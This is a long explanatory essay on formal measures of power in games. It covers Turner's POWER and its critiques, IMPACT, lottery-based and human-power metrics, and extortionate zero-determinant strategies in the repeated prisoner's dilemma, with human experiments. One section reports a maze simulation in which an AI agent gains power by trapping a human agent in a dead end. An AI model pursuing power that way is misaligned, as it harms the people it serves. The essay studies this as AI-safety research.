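midco and TurnTrout also suspect that if all the players have identical payoffs, each has as much POWER as she possibly could. This can't be true of every combination of strategies. Suppose that Ada and Ben both get 2 if they both go right, 1 if they both go left, and nothing if they part. While both go left, neither can get more than 1 by changing alone, so each has a POWER of 1, although 2 is possible. Even players who want exactly the same thing can lack the power to get it if they have settled on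 the wrong plan.

### Objections to the measure

A reader, adamShimi, complained that the theorem restates something obvious, that better play in a zero-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that his own first guess had been wrong, and that he valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as the earlier single-agent results. On rereading, adamShimi saw that the formula measures how well each player could do if everything else stayed the same, and that several players can score high on this at once. He then liked it slightly more. The proof is short, but the exact relation between excess POWER and mistakes seems less obvious than the slogan that not everyone can win.

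His other worry was that we have to know what the players will do before we can calculate anyone's POWER. The theorem covers every combination of strategies, so proving it doesn't require this knowledge, but measuring a particular player's POWER does. Assuming an equilibrium helps in a two-player constant-sum game, where each player's average payoff is the same in every equilibrium. In other games, the equilibria can differ, as when Ada and Ben might settle on either left or right. And real players are often away from equilibrium, where POWER and security levels differ.

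Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, was troubled that total POWER grows as everyone plays worse, since playing worse doesn't make the players of a zero-sum game better off overall. He suggested measuring "useful power", each player's share of the total. Turner thought it misleading to force a constant sum on a quantity that doesn't have one. The measure is also undefined in matching pennies when both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, because total POWER is then zero.

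Turner himself pointed out that the measure doesn't account for who commits first. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, a driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel can make the other swerve. The formula doesn't capture this influence because it takes the other driver's strategy as given.

POWER also fits chess awkwardly. Each player has one goal, to win, so averaging over goals adds nothing. Players value pieces in the centre of the board partly because these leave them good answers to whatever the opponent tries next. If we calculate POWER against one fixed strategy, the ability to answer other strategies doesn't raise the score. The authors planned to extend the measure to games with several stages, which would let a player's POWER vary with the position. But as long as the opponent's whole strategy stays fixed, the measure would still leave out any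 flexibility the player doesn't need against that strategy.

Turner later added a caution to the copy of Stavrianos's post on his own website. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat the reward function used to train an AI system as a statement of its goals, because reward changes how the system behaves but need not become what the system wants. The theorem still holds, since its proof uses only payoffs, but anyone who applies it to a trained system needs separate evidence about what that system is trying to do.

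### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used a version of POWER to ask whether agents with unrelated goals would still come into conflict. One simulated agent, H, stood for a human, and the other, A, for a powerful AI system. The researchers gave H a random reward function and let it learn its best behaviour in a fixed environment. They then froze H's behaviour, gave A an independently drawn reward function, and let A learn its best behaviour against H. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions and averaged the future reward each agent could expect from each starting position.

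After trying a three-by-three grid, they used a maze with 31 cells, which gives 961 combinations of positions for the two agents. Rewards lay between 0 and 1. In one set of runs the agents were short-sighted, so that a reward one step later counted for only a tenth as much. In the other set they were far-sighted, and it counted for 99 percent as much. The researchers also ran both sets with a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell. Across all the positions, they found these correlations between H's POWER and A's:

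| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four are negative, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were unrelated. In one comparison, with short-sighted agents that could share a cell, H's POWER was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction, where A could move in more directions.

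Forbidding the agents to share a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart, and the conflict between them eased. When the agents were far-sighted, A could trap H in a dead-end corridor, and A's POWER was highest exactly when H stood where A could block the way out. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once a reward one step later was worth somewhat more than 90 percent of an immediate one.

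This is early work on very small worlds, and the design accounts for part of the result. Each agent's reward depended on where both agents stood, so each could lower the other's reward even when they could walk through each other. The agents were also far from equal, because A adapted to H while H kept the behaviour it had learned before A began to learn. H's score is therefore not strictly POWER, since H never made its best reply to A. The negative correlations may partly reflect H's inability to respond. Testing comparably capable agents would require letting both learn from each other.

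### Other measures, and what they hold fixed

Some researchers focus more on the damage an agent could do than on what it could gain. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) study teams of artificial agents that learn a shared task. They warn that if training rewards only success at the task, power can become so concentrated that one agent's failure or hostility ruins everyone's reward. They argue for explicitly limiting that concentration.

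We can measure this exposure as the harm another agent could do by changing one action while everyone else acts as before. If both suspects in the prisoner's dilemma stay silent, Ben could add five years to Ada's sentence by confessing. If both confess, he can't make her sentence any longer, so the measure is zero even though she is serving five years. A low score can therefore mean either that Ada is safe or that Ben is already doing her as much harm as he can.

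In a two-player zero-sum game, the greatest harm Ben could do Ada equals the extra payoff he could get, which is his POWER minus his expected payoff. The players' total POWER is therefore the sum of the greatest harm each could do the other.

*IMPACT*, a companion measure to POWER that midco proposed in work he described as unreviewed, concerns what a player actually does. We hold everyone's strategy fixed, including hers, and ask how much the expected outcome changes when we learn which action she took. Let $O$ be the outcome expressed as a number, and let $k$ stand for whatever her choice directly depends on, such as a signal she has seen. The IMPACT of her action $a_i$ is

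$$I(a_i) = \mathbb{E}[O \mid k, a_i] - \mathbb{E}[O \mid k].$$

The $k$ prevents us from mistaking correlation for influence, which midco illustrates with a game. A referee tosses a coin, everyone shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. People who shout "heads" always win, but their shouting doesn't cause the win. Once we know how the coin landed, knowing what someone shouted adds no information about whether they win, so the shout has no IMPACT.

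In another of his examples, each player tosses a fair coin, and they all win if the number of heads is odd. As in matching pennies with two fair tosses, learning how one player's coin landed doesn't change the odds of winning, so everyone's IMPACT is zero. Now suppose that in matching pennies Ben always shows heads while Ada tosses her coin. Her IMPACT is 1 when the coins match and −1 when they don't. Ben's is zero because he always does the same thing. He could still change any single result, but IMPACT doesn't count options that a player never uses.

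midco proved that IMPACT is scarce too. Its variance, a standard measure of how widely a quantity spreads around its average, cannot add up to more than the variance of the outcome:

$$\sum_i \operatorname{Var}\big(I(a_i)\big)\le \operatorname{Var}(O).$$

The players' total IMPACT is therefore limited, whether or not their goals conflict. With two fair tosses, nobody has any. midco suspects, but has not proved, that IMPACT is closely related to the Shapley value, a well-known way of dividing the credit for a joint result, and that his two scarcity results have a common explanation.

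POWER and IMPACT are both numbers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, instead compares situations by the *lotteries* available to an agent, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that she could produce. One situation gives her more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. If Ben tosses fairly, Ada can produce only an even chance of a match. If he shows heads 60 percent of the time, she can produce any chance from 40 to 60 percent, so she has more power. We don't have to assign payoffs or average over goals to see this.

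Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to prefer the situation with more power in this sense. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to prefer it. He also considers a looser definition that compares only the shapes of the ranges, regardless of which particular outcomes the agent can bring about. By that definition, the agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with more power as the one with less, but not always more likely.

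The drawback is that the three definitions leave many pairs of situations unranked. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, Ada can pick either of two outcomes with certainty. In the other, she can aim at any of the four and will succeed 90 percent of the time. None of the definitions ranks these situations, because each offers something the other lacks. Tarsney concludes that the general tendency to seek power may be of limited use for predicting what an agent will do, though more useful if the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. His framework also has only one decision-maker. It can represent other people only as chance events with fixed probabilities, so it can't model an opponent who responds.

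Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do give a number, and they include more of what prevents people from using their options. They want robots that increase human power, so they need to measure how much power a person has. A goal, for them, is an event the person might want to bring about. If $V(g)$ is the probability that she would achieve the goal $g$ when she aimed for it, her power is

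$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta>1.$$

Someone who can achieve either of two goals for certain has a power of 1, and each doubling of the number of goals adds 1. The exponent $\zeta$ sets how much reliability counts. With $\zeta=2$, Ada's sure choice between two outcomes scores 1, and her 90 percent reliable choice among four scores $\log_2(4\times0.81)$, or about 1.7. This measure ranks the two choices, which Tarsney's definitions leave unranked, but the order depends on the exponent. With $\zeta=8$, the sure choice would score higher.

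Heitzig and Potham model a person who acts partly from habit, makes mistakes, and has fixed expectations about other people that may be wrong. $V(g)$ is her probability of reaching $g$ given those limits, so it can be lower than the best probability she could reach in principle. Suppose Ada is convinced that Ben always shows tails, when he always shows heads. Whichever result she wants, she will tend to choose the face that produces the other one. Her POWER is still 1 because a winning reply exists, but she has very little power by Heitzig and Potham's measure because she is unlikely to find that reply. Similarly, two chess beginners each have the POWER to win by moves that neither of them can find.

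The model treats the robot differently from the other people. The person plans as if the robot will take the worst action it has not already ruled out, but the robot uses what it will actually do when it assesses how much power she has. Heitzig and Potham chose this cautious planning because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments, and they admit that it isn't meant to be realistic. The robot can improve the worst case she has to plan for by ruling out some of its actions in advance, even without knowing what she wants.

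## A player who can fix her opponent's score: the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Ada's POWER depends on how Ben plays. But if they play the prisoner's dilemma many times, Ada can fix Ben's average payoff, whatever he does. Press and Dyson (2012) showed this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. The result surprised researchers, who had studied the game for decades.

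In each round, both players choose at once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), which correspond to staying silent and confessing. The payoffs are now points to win:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ada defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is still each player's best choice in a single round, but both players now see the result of each round before the next one, so they can react to each other. Each wants a high average score over the whole game.

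The simplest reactive strategies look back only one round. We can write such a strategy for Ada as four numbers, her probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, where each pair lists her move first. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0) is tit-for-tat, which copies Ben's last move. Tit-for-tat won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs.

### Why Ben's strategy drops out

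Press and Dyson wrote the players' long-run averages as determinants, which are quantities from matrix algebra, and found that Ada can choose her four numbers so that one of these determinants is zero. That is why we call such rules *zero-determinant strategies*. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2012) gives a much shorter argument, taken from *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012). The only quantity needed in this argument is how often Ada cooperates.

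Let $p_{CC}$, $p_{CD}$, $p_{DC}$ and $p_{DD}$ be Ada's probabilities of cooperating after a round that ends in CC, CD, DC and DD. Let $v_{CC}(n)$ be the probability that round $n$ ends in CC, and define $v_{CD}(n)$, $v_{DC}(n)$ and $v_{DD}(n)$ in the same way. Ben may use any strategy, with memory of any length.

1. Ada cooperates in round $n$ with probability $x_n = v_{CC}(n)+v_{CD}(n)$, since those are the two outcomes in which she cooperated.
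2. Her strategy determines the probability that she cooperates in the next round: $x_{n+1} = p_{CC}v_{CC}(n)+p_{CD}v_{CD}(n)+p_{DC}v_{DC}(n)+p_{DD}v_{DD}(n)$.
3. Subtracting the first from the second gives
$$x_{n+1}-x_n=(p_{CC}-1)\,v_{CC}(n)+(p_{CD}-1)\,v_{CD}(n)+p_{DC}\,v_{DC}(n)+p_{DD}\,v_{DD}(n).$$
4. Now add up this equation for rounds 1 to $N$. On the left, everything cancels except $x_{N+1}-x_1$, which lies between −1 and 1.
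5. Divide by $N$. As the game gets longer, the left side shrinks to zero. If $\bar v_{CC}$ is the long-run share of rounds that end in CC, and so on, then
$$(p_{CC}-1)\,\bar v_{CC}+(p_{CD}-1)\,\bar v_{CD}+p_{DC}\,\bar v_{DC}+p_{DD}\,\bar v_{DD}=0.$$

The equation expresses the fact that, over a long game, Ada switches from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back, give or take once. Ben's strategy affects the four shares, but they must satisfy the equation whatever he does, and its coefficients depend only on Ada's strategy. If she makes the coefficients proportional to some quantity, that quantity must average zero over the game.

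### Holding Ben's average at 2

Suppose Ada wants Ben to average 2 points per round. She uses the strategy (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

| Last round | Ben's payoff | Ben's payoff minus 2 | Ada's chance of cooperating | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| **CD** | 5 | 3 | 1/4 | −3/4 |
| **DC** | 0 | −2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **DD** | 1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each coefficient is −1/4 times the amount by which Ben's payoff exceeds 2. The coefficients average zero over the long run, so Ben's payoff averages 2.

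We can check this against two opponents. If Ben always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. Let $x$ be the share of rounds in which Ada cooperates. Then $x=\tfrac34x+\tfrac12(1-x)$, so $x=\tfrac23$. Ben gets 3 points in two thirds of the rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 2. If Ben always defects, only CD and DD occur, and Ada cooperates a quarter of the time after either outcome. Ben gets 5 points in a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest, so he again averages 2.

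The strategy works because Ben's payoff in any round depends so heavily on Ada's move. When she cooperates, he gets at least 3, and when she defects, he gets at most 1. She can therefore hold his average anywhere between 1 and 3 by adjusting how often she cooperates. To fix it at $r$, she can use

$$\Big(\frac{r+1}{4},\ \frac{r-1}{4},\ \frac{r}{4},\ \frac{r-1}{4}\Big), \qquad 1\le r\le 3.$$

Unlike the fair toss in matching pennies, this formula gives Ada a range of targets for Ben's score. She can reach any of them whatever Ben does, so she steers his score in the full sense. Press and Dyson knew of no earlier description of these strategies, but Akin points out that Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already described ones that fix the opponent's score and called them *equalizers*.

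Ada cannot fix her own score this way. Cooperating brings her 3 or 0, and defecting brings her 5 or 1. So if her target is 2, either move can leave her above or below it, depending on what Ben does, and adjusting how often she cooperates won't reliably correct her average. For any other target between 0 and 5, at least one of her two moves can likewise leave her on either side of it.

While she holds Ben's average at 2, her own depends on how he plays. It ranges from 0.75 if he always defects to 3.67 if he always cooperates, and he has no reason to prefer either, since he gets 2 regardless. Always defecting would have guaranteed her an average of 1, her security level, so fixing Ben's score can leave her worse off than that.

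She could still use her control to give Ben a reason to behave differently. Press and Dyson suggest that she might vary his score according to some feature of his last 1,000 moves. If she moved his average towards 3 when he had cooperated a lot and towards 1 when he hadn't, Ben would learn to cooperate, provided he cares about points. She would have to make these changes slowly, since she can judge his behaviour only by averaging over many rounds.

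### Taking three times Ben's surplus

A more direct way to give Ben an incentive is to tie his score to hers. Both players get 1 if they always defect, so let us call whatever a player averages above 1 her surplus. With the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), Ada's surplus is always three times Ben's. The coefficients are −2/13, −1/2, 7/26 and 0. In the four outcomes, Ada's surplus minus three times Ben's is −4, −13, 7 and 0, which is exactly 26 times the coefficients. This quantity must therefore average zero:

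$$s_A-1=3\,(s_B-1),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their average scores. Press and Dyson call such strategies *extortionate*.

If Ben always cooperates, Ada cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. He averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and she averages 41/11, or about 3.73. If he always defects, she eventually defects for good, and both then score 1 per round. Ben does best by always cooperating, although every point he gains brings Ada three.

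Ada also avoids the risk she ran when she fixed his score. The two surpluses always have the same sign, and they can't both be negative, because the players' payoffs add up to at least 2 in every round. So her average is never below 1 or below Ben's.

She can choose other factors than three, but her gains soon level off. When Ben cooperates fully, the scores are:

| Extortion factor | Ada's average | Ben's average |
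|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| **3** | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| **10** | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| **100** | 4.31 | 1.03 |

As the factor grows, her average approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1, where he gains nothing by cooperating. A factor of 1 makes their scores equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce this equality.

Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who repeatedly makes small changes to his strategy that raise his own score. Ada used a factor of 5. In all ten runs, which differed in how easily he could change each part of his strategy, he ended up giving her the highest score her strategy allowed, about 3.94 points to his 1.59. They expected this to happen generally with these payoffs but had not proved it.

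### When Ben understands what Ada is doing

That simulated opponent treats Ada's strategy as fixed. If Ben realises that she chose it and could choose another, he has a reason to refuse. Press and Dyson compare his position to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Ben can refuse by defecting in every round. With a factor of three, he then scores 0.91 points less per round than if he always cooperated, but Ada scores 2.73 less, and he may hope that she will lower the factor to get him to cooperate again.

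His refusal is pointless if she can't or won't change her strategy. Press and Dyson describe her as having "gone to lunch" and left it running. Her advantage therefore depends on commitment, as it does for the driver in Chicken who throws away her steering wheel. If each player had to choose in advance between extorting with a factor of three and always cooperating, they would be playing a version of Chicken. A player would get 3.73 for extorting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1.91 for cooperating with an extortioner, and 1 for mutual extortion. The rules don't favour Ada over Ben. She comes out ahead if she alone knows about these strategies or commits herself first, provided that Ben then prefers a small gain to none. Whether people do prefer it has to be tested by experiment.

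If both players know about the strategies and each fixes the other's score, neither has any control over their own. Ada might hold Ben at 2 while he holds her at 3. Press and Dyson suggest that the players could negotiate to set each other's scores at 3. Neither could then raise their own score by defecting.

Two extortioners do much worse. If each insists on three times the other's surplus, then Ada's surplus has to be nine times itself, so it must be zero. Both score 1, as they would if they both always defected.

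Players can never enforce relations that contradict each other. Ueda and Tanaka (2020) proved this for any number of players and actions in *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*. They suppose that some enforced relations conflict, such as "Ben averages 2" and "Ben averages 3". Subtracting one from the other leaves the constant 1, which the players' strategies would have to force to average zero, and Ueda and Tanaka show that no combination of strategies can do so. As in the two-line proof about forcing incompatible outcomes, the averages that result when all the players carry out their strategies must satisfy every relation.

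This gives a second proof that Ben can't fix his own score. If he could hold it at 3, Ada could still hold it at 2, and the two relations would conflict. It also means a member of an alliance can't sabotage the others by secretly enforcing a relation that contradicts theirs.

In games with more than two actions, one player can sometimes fix both scores. Ueda and Tanaka construct a symmetric game with three actions in which Ada can hold both scores at zero, but she could do this just by repeating one action that gives both players zero whatever Ben does. They also show that if one player can fix both scores in a symmetric two-player game, the scores must be equal. If Ada could fix her score at 3 and Ben's at 2, Ben could fix his at 3 and hers at 2, and the relations would conflict again.

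### How long the game has to last

The derivation relied on a very long game, but we can also use it to see how quickly Ben's expected average approaches the score chosen for him. If we stop at step 4 with the strategy that holds Ben at 2, his expected total after $N$ rounds is within 4 points of $2N$. His expected average is therefore between 1.6 and 2.4 after ten rounds, and between 1.96 and 2.04 after a hundred. In any particular game, his actual average can be further from 2 by chance.

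*Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for every zero-determinant strategy. Earlier accounts usually assumed that the shares of CC, CD, DC and DD converge in the long run, but Ben can prevent that. Suppose Ada plays tit-for-tat, and Ben cooperates for two rounds, defects for six, cooperates for eighteen, and keeps tripling the length of each stretch. The shares then swing back and forth forever. Ueda's bound still holds, and it implies that Ada's and Ben's total scores never differ by more than 5 points. Ueda notes that some strategies have a smaller bound and so give tighter control. He also notes that McAvoy and co-authors have proposed an algorithm that learns zero-determinant strategies.

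In many situations, nobody knows which round will be the last. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) studies games that continue after each round with a fixed probability, and works out exactly which relations a player can enforce on the expected scores. The lower this probability, the fewer relations she can enforce.

Ada can hold Ben's expected average at 2 only if the chance of another round is always at least one half. Suppose it is exactly one half. She can then cooperate with probability one half in the first round and use (1, 0, 1/2, 0) after that. If Ben always defects, he expects 3 points in the first round and 1 point in total from any later rounds. If he always cooperates, he expects 1.5 points in the first round and 2.5 in total from any later rounds. Either way, he expects 4 points from a game that lasts two rounds on average.

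Equal scores are harder to enforce. Dimou and McAvoy prove that tit-for-tat guarantees them only if the game never ends. Ben can defect in the first round and get 5 points to Ada's 0. If the game might stop there, Ada cannot be sure of a chance to catch up.

They also show that a longer memory would not give a player more control. Any relation that she can enforce with a complicated strategy, she can also enforce using only her opponent's last move and the probabilities she last used herself. Press and Dyson had shown something similar for the opponent. If Ada remembers only one round, any long-memory strategy of Ben's can be replaced by a short-memory one that gives exactly the same average scores.

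### Larger groups

*Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2018) extends the theory to groups. One example is the *public goods game*. Each of $n$ members has one point and decides whether to put it into a common pool. An organiser multiplies the pool by $r$, which is more than 1 but less than $n$, and shares it equally among all members. If all contribute, each gains $r-1$. But each point contributed returns only $r/n$ to its contributor, so everyone is tempted to hold back.

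Suppose Ada wants to fix the average payoff of the other members. As in the two-player game, her contribution must lift their average to the target or above whatever they do, and withholding it must leave them at the target or below. If she contributes and nobody else does, they get $r/n$ each. If she withholds and everyone else contributes, they get $r(n-1)/n-1$. So she needs

$$\frac{r}{n}\ \ge\ \frac{r(n-1)}{n}-1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\le\frac{2r}{r-1}.$$

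With a multiplier of 1.5, the limit is six members, and the range of averages she can choose from narrows well before that:

| Members | Others' average if Ada contributes | Others' average if she withholds | Averages she can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | at least 0.5 | at most 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| **4** | at least 0.375 | at most 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| **5** | at least 0.3 | at most 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
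| **6** | at least 0.25 | at most 0.25 | only 0.25 |
| **7** | at least 0.21 | at most 0.29 | none |

She loses this power in groups of more than four when the multiplier is 2, and in groups of more than three when it is 3.

She can still partly tie her score to theirs. In a group of thirty with a multiplier of 1.5, she can enforce a surplus about 3.2 times the others' average. In a group of any size, she can match their average by contributing with a probability equal to the share of the others who contributed in the previous round. Neither rule determines how high the scores will be, and if the others stop contributing, she ends up with nothing, as they do.

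Players can regain control by forming an alliance whose members all use the same zero-determinant strategy. To extort by an arbitrarily large factor, the alliance needs at least a share $(r-1)/r$ of the group. For a multiplier of 1.5, this is one third, or ten members out of thirty. If all twenty outsiders contribute and the allies don't, the pool of 20 points becomes 30, and each outsider gets back the one point he put in. The outsiders can't profit unless the allies contribute, so the allies can control how much they profit. The same ten members can also fix the outsiders' average score at any value from 0 to 0.5, and six would be enough to fix it at some value. When contributions are more productive, the outsiders can do more for one another, so the alliance has to be larger. With a multiplier of 3, it needs twenty members out of thirty.

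These results hold even if the outsiders form an alliance of their own, but they depend on the game. In the *volunteer's dilemma*, every player gets a benefit $b$ if at least one volunteers, and each volunteer loses $c$. Any outsider can guarantee himself $b-c$ by volunteering every time, so no alliance can hold him below that, however large it is. With $b=1.5$ and $c=1$, he is sure of 0.5, and the alliance's extortion factor can't exceed 3.

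Extortion isn't necessarily an alliance's best strategy, either. Hilbe and colleagues simulated groups of seven with a multiplier of 3. The outsiders used random strategies based on the previous round. Extortionate alliances had the largest lead over the outsiders, but once an alliance was big enough, its members earned more if they were generous and accepted a larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation. When extortionate allies retaliate against outsiders who defect, they also hurt each other.

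### Extortion and generosity in a population

Press and Dyson claimed in their title that these strategies "dominate any evolutionary opponent", but by "evolutionary opponent" they meant a single player who keeps adjusting his strategy to raise his own score. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, admired the paper but complained of the hype and misinterpretation around it. Biological evolution takes place in populations, where the users of a successful strategy increasingly meet one another as it spreads, and two extortioners who meet get only 1 point each.

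Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable, and that populations that start with them evolve towards less coercive ones. The exception was players who can recognise their own kind, since they can cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund likewise concluded that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution, but can help cooperation emerge. Judging by the scores above, this may be because cooperators can spread more easily among extortioners than among players who always defect. A lone cooperator among players who always defect gets nothing, while they get about 1 each. Among extortioners with a factor of three, she gets 1.91, while they get only about 1 from each other.

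Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified zero-determinant strategies that do well in populations. They call these strategies *generous* because a player who uses one sometimes cooperates even after her opponent has defected. For example, if Ada uses the strategy (1, 3/10, 4/5, 1/5), her average score falls short of 3 by twice as much as Ben's does. She never averages more than he does, but he can't average more than 3, and he averages 3 only if they both cooperate essentially all the time.

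The table compares this strategy with extortion by a factor of three. Each entry is the row player's average score against the column player.

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| **Generous player** | 1.4 | 3.0 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner scores 2.2 and the generous player 1.4. But against either kind of opponent, a generous player scores more than an extortioner would. Generous players can therefore spread through a population of extortioners and, once common, keep extortioners from spreading again.

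Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies resist replacement by other strategies in all but the smallest populations, and can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy. This example also shows the exception for small populations, since the extortioner outscores the generous player when they are the only two. When one extortioner and three generous players all play each other, the extortioner averages 2.2 and each generous player about 2.47.

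Akin identifies a wider class of strategies that support cooperation, which he calls *good*. Ada's strategy is good if she always cooperates after mutual cooperation and Ben can't average 3 or more unless both of them average exactly 3. With these payoffs, she needs $p_{CC}=1$ and

$$\tfrac23\,p_{DC}<1-p_{CD}, \qquad p_{DD}<1-p_{CD}.$$

The generous strategy above passes both tests. The rule (1, 0, 0, 1), which repeats a move that did well and changes one that did badly, narrowly fails the second. If Ben always defects against it, Ada alternates between cooperating and defecting. He averages 3, as he would by cooperating, but she averages only 0.5. Ada can prevent this kind of exploitation with a good strategy, but she can't make Ben cooperate.

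These results don't identify a single best strategy. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of computer tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well across all settings. An extortioner enforces a fixed relation between her score and each opponent's in any tournament that lasts long enough, but her total also depends on how many opponents respond by cooperating.

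## What happened when people faced an extortionate opponent

An extortioner should do well against anyone who only tries to raise their own score, because that person ends up cooperating. But people may also care whether the split is fair, or hope the other side will relent if they refuse to cooperate.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 first-year biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students knew the payoffs and knew that they would keep the same "co-player" for many rounds. The researchers didn't tell them how many rounds they would play or whether the co-player was a person. The payoffs were the ones Press and Dyson used, with each point worth 10 cents. Mutual cooperation earned each side 30 cents a round, and mutual defection earned each side 10 cents.

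Two of the four programs were extortionate and two were generous. The strongly extortionate program kept its surplus over 10 cents at three times the student's surplus, and the mildly extortionate one at one and a half times. One generous program kept its shortfall from 30 cents at three times the student's shortfall, and the other at one and a half times. Against each program, a student could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round. If all the students had done so, the strongly extortionate program would have averaged about 37 cents to their 19, the mildly extortionate one 33 to their 25, and both the generous programs and the students facing them would have averaged 30.

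The students cooperated much less than that. The averages below are in cents per round.

| Program | Students | Students' cooperation rate | Program's average | Students' average | Students' average expected from the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong extortion** | 16 | 30% | 19.2 | 12.8 | 12.3 to 13.1 |
| **Mild extortion** | 14 | 40% | 20.8 | 16.5 | 16.4 to 17.2 |
| **Mild generosity** | 14 | 65% | 23.5 | 26.0 | 25.7 to 26.4 |
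| **Strong generosity** | 16 | 70% | 23.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 to 28.5 |

The extortionate programs finished ahead of 29 of their 30 opponents and tied with the other in a game where each side cooperated only once. But they averaged 19.9 cents, while the generous programs averaged 23.6. Overall, the students cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7 percent against the generous ones.

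The last column combines the relation each program enforces with the margin that Hilbe and colleagues calculated for a game of 60 rounds. All four student averages fall within those limits, which are less than a cent apart, although individual games deviated more. So the programs controlled the relation between the two scores about as well as the theory predicts, but how high both scores went depended on the students' willingness to cooperate.

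### What it cost to refuse

Against the strongly extortionate program, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less per round, and the program earned 2.9 cents less. Each cent a student gave up by refusing to cooperate therefore cost the program 2.6 cents. Hilbe and colleagues call this costly punishment and note that the ratio is close to those in experiments where people can pay to fine one another.

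But the ratio is weak evidence of how keen the students were to punish, because it roughly follows from the program's factor of three. Against mild extortion, where the factor is one and a half, the losses were 2.5 and 1.7 cents, again close to the ratio the strategy is designed to produce.

Students' cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. With the extortionate programs, it rose from 30 to 40 percent, an increase small enough to be chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous one. Four students cooperated fully with an extortionate program at the end. They said afterwards that they had wanted to establish mutual cooperation, although most of them realised that their opponent was somewhat more selfish.

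### Longer games against a known program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that 60 rounds gave people too little time to learn, and that it mattered whether they knew they were playing a program. They tested both ideas on 256 students at Zhejiang University in China, using the strongly extortionate and strongly generous strategies from the German experiment. Students played either 60 or 500 rounds, plus a few more so that they couldn't tell which would be the last. Half were told they faced "a fixed computer program", and half only that they faced a fixed opponent. Each combination of length, information and strategy had 32 students.

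| | Students not told it was a program | Students told it was a program |
|---|---|---|
| **60 rounds** | Generosity earned more | No significant difference |
| **500 rounds** | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin | Extortion earned more |

In the long games against a known program, extortion averaged 2.94 points per round and generosity 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3, the score for constant mutual cooperation, and as a group they averaged 3.13 over the last 60 rounds. The students cooperated at similar rates against both strategies, 68 percent against extortion and 65 percent against generosity. When the rates are similar, extortion scores higher because the generous program loses far more to opponents who defect. Against someone who always defects, the generous program averages 0.69 points per round and the extortionate one averages 1.

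The students did worse against extortion, averaging about 1.65 points compared with 2.75 against generosity. We calculated these averages from the relations that the programs enforce.

Telling students what they were playing seems to have mattered more than lengthening the game. A longer game without this information only increased the generous strategy's lead. When students were told but the game was short, neither strategy clearly won, though with 32 students in each group a modest lead could have gone unnoticed. The extortioner gained from a longer game only when students were told, and their cooperation with it then rose from 56 percent in the first hundred rounds to 76 percent in the last hundred.

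But a player who is told that her opponent is a "fixed computer program" learns that it has no intentions she might resent and that refusing won't change its behaviour. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human who used a fixed strategy.

### Punishment, habit or failure to learn

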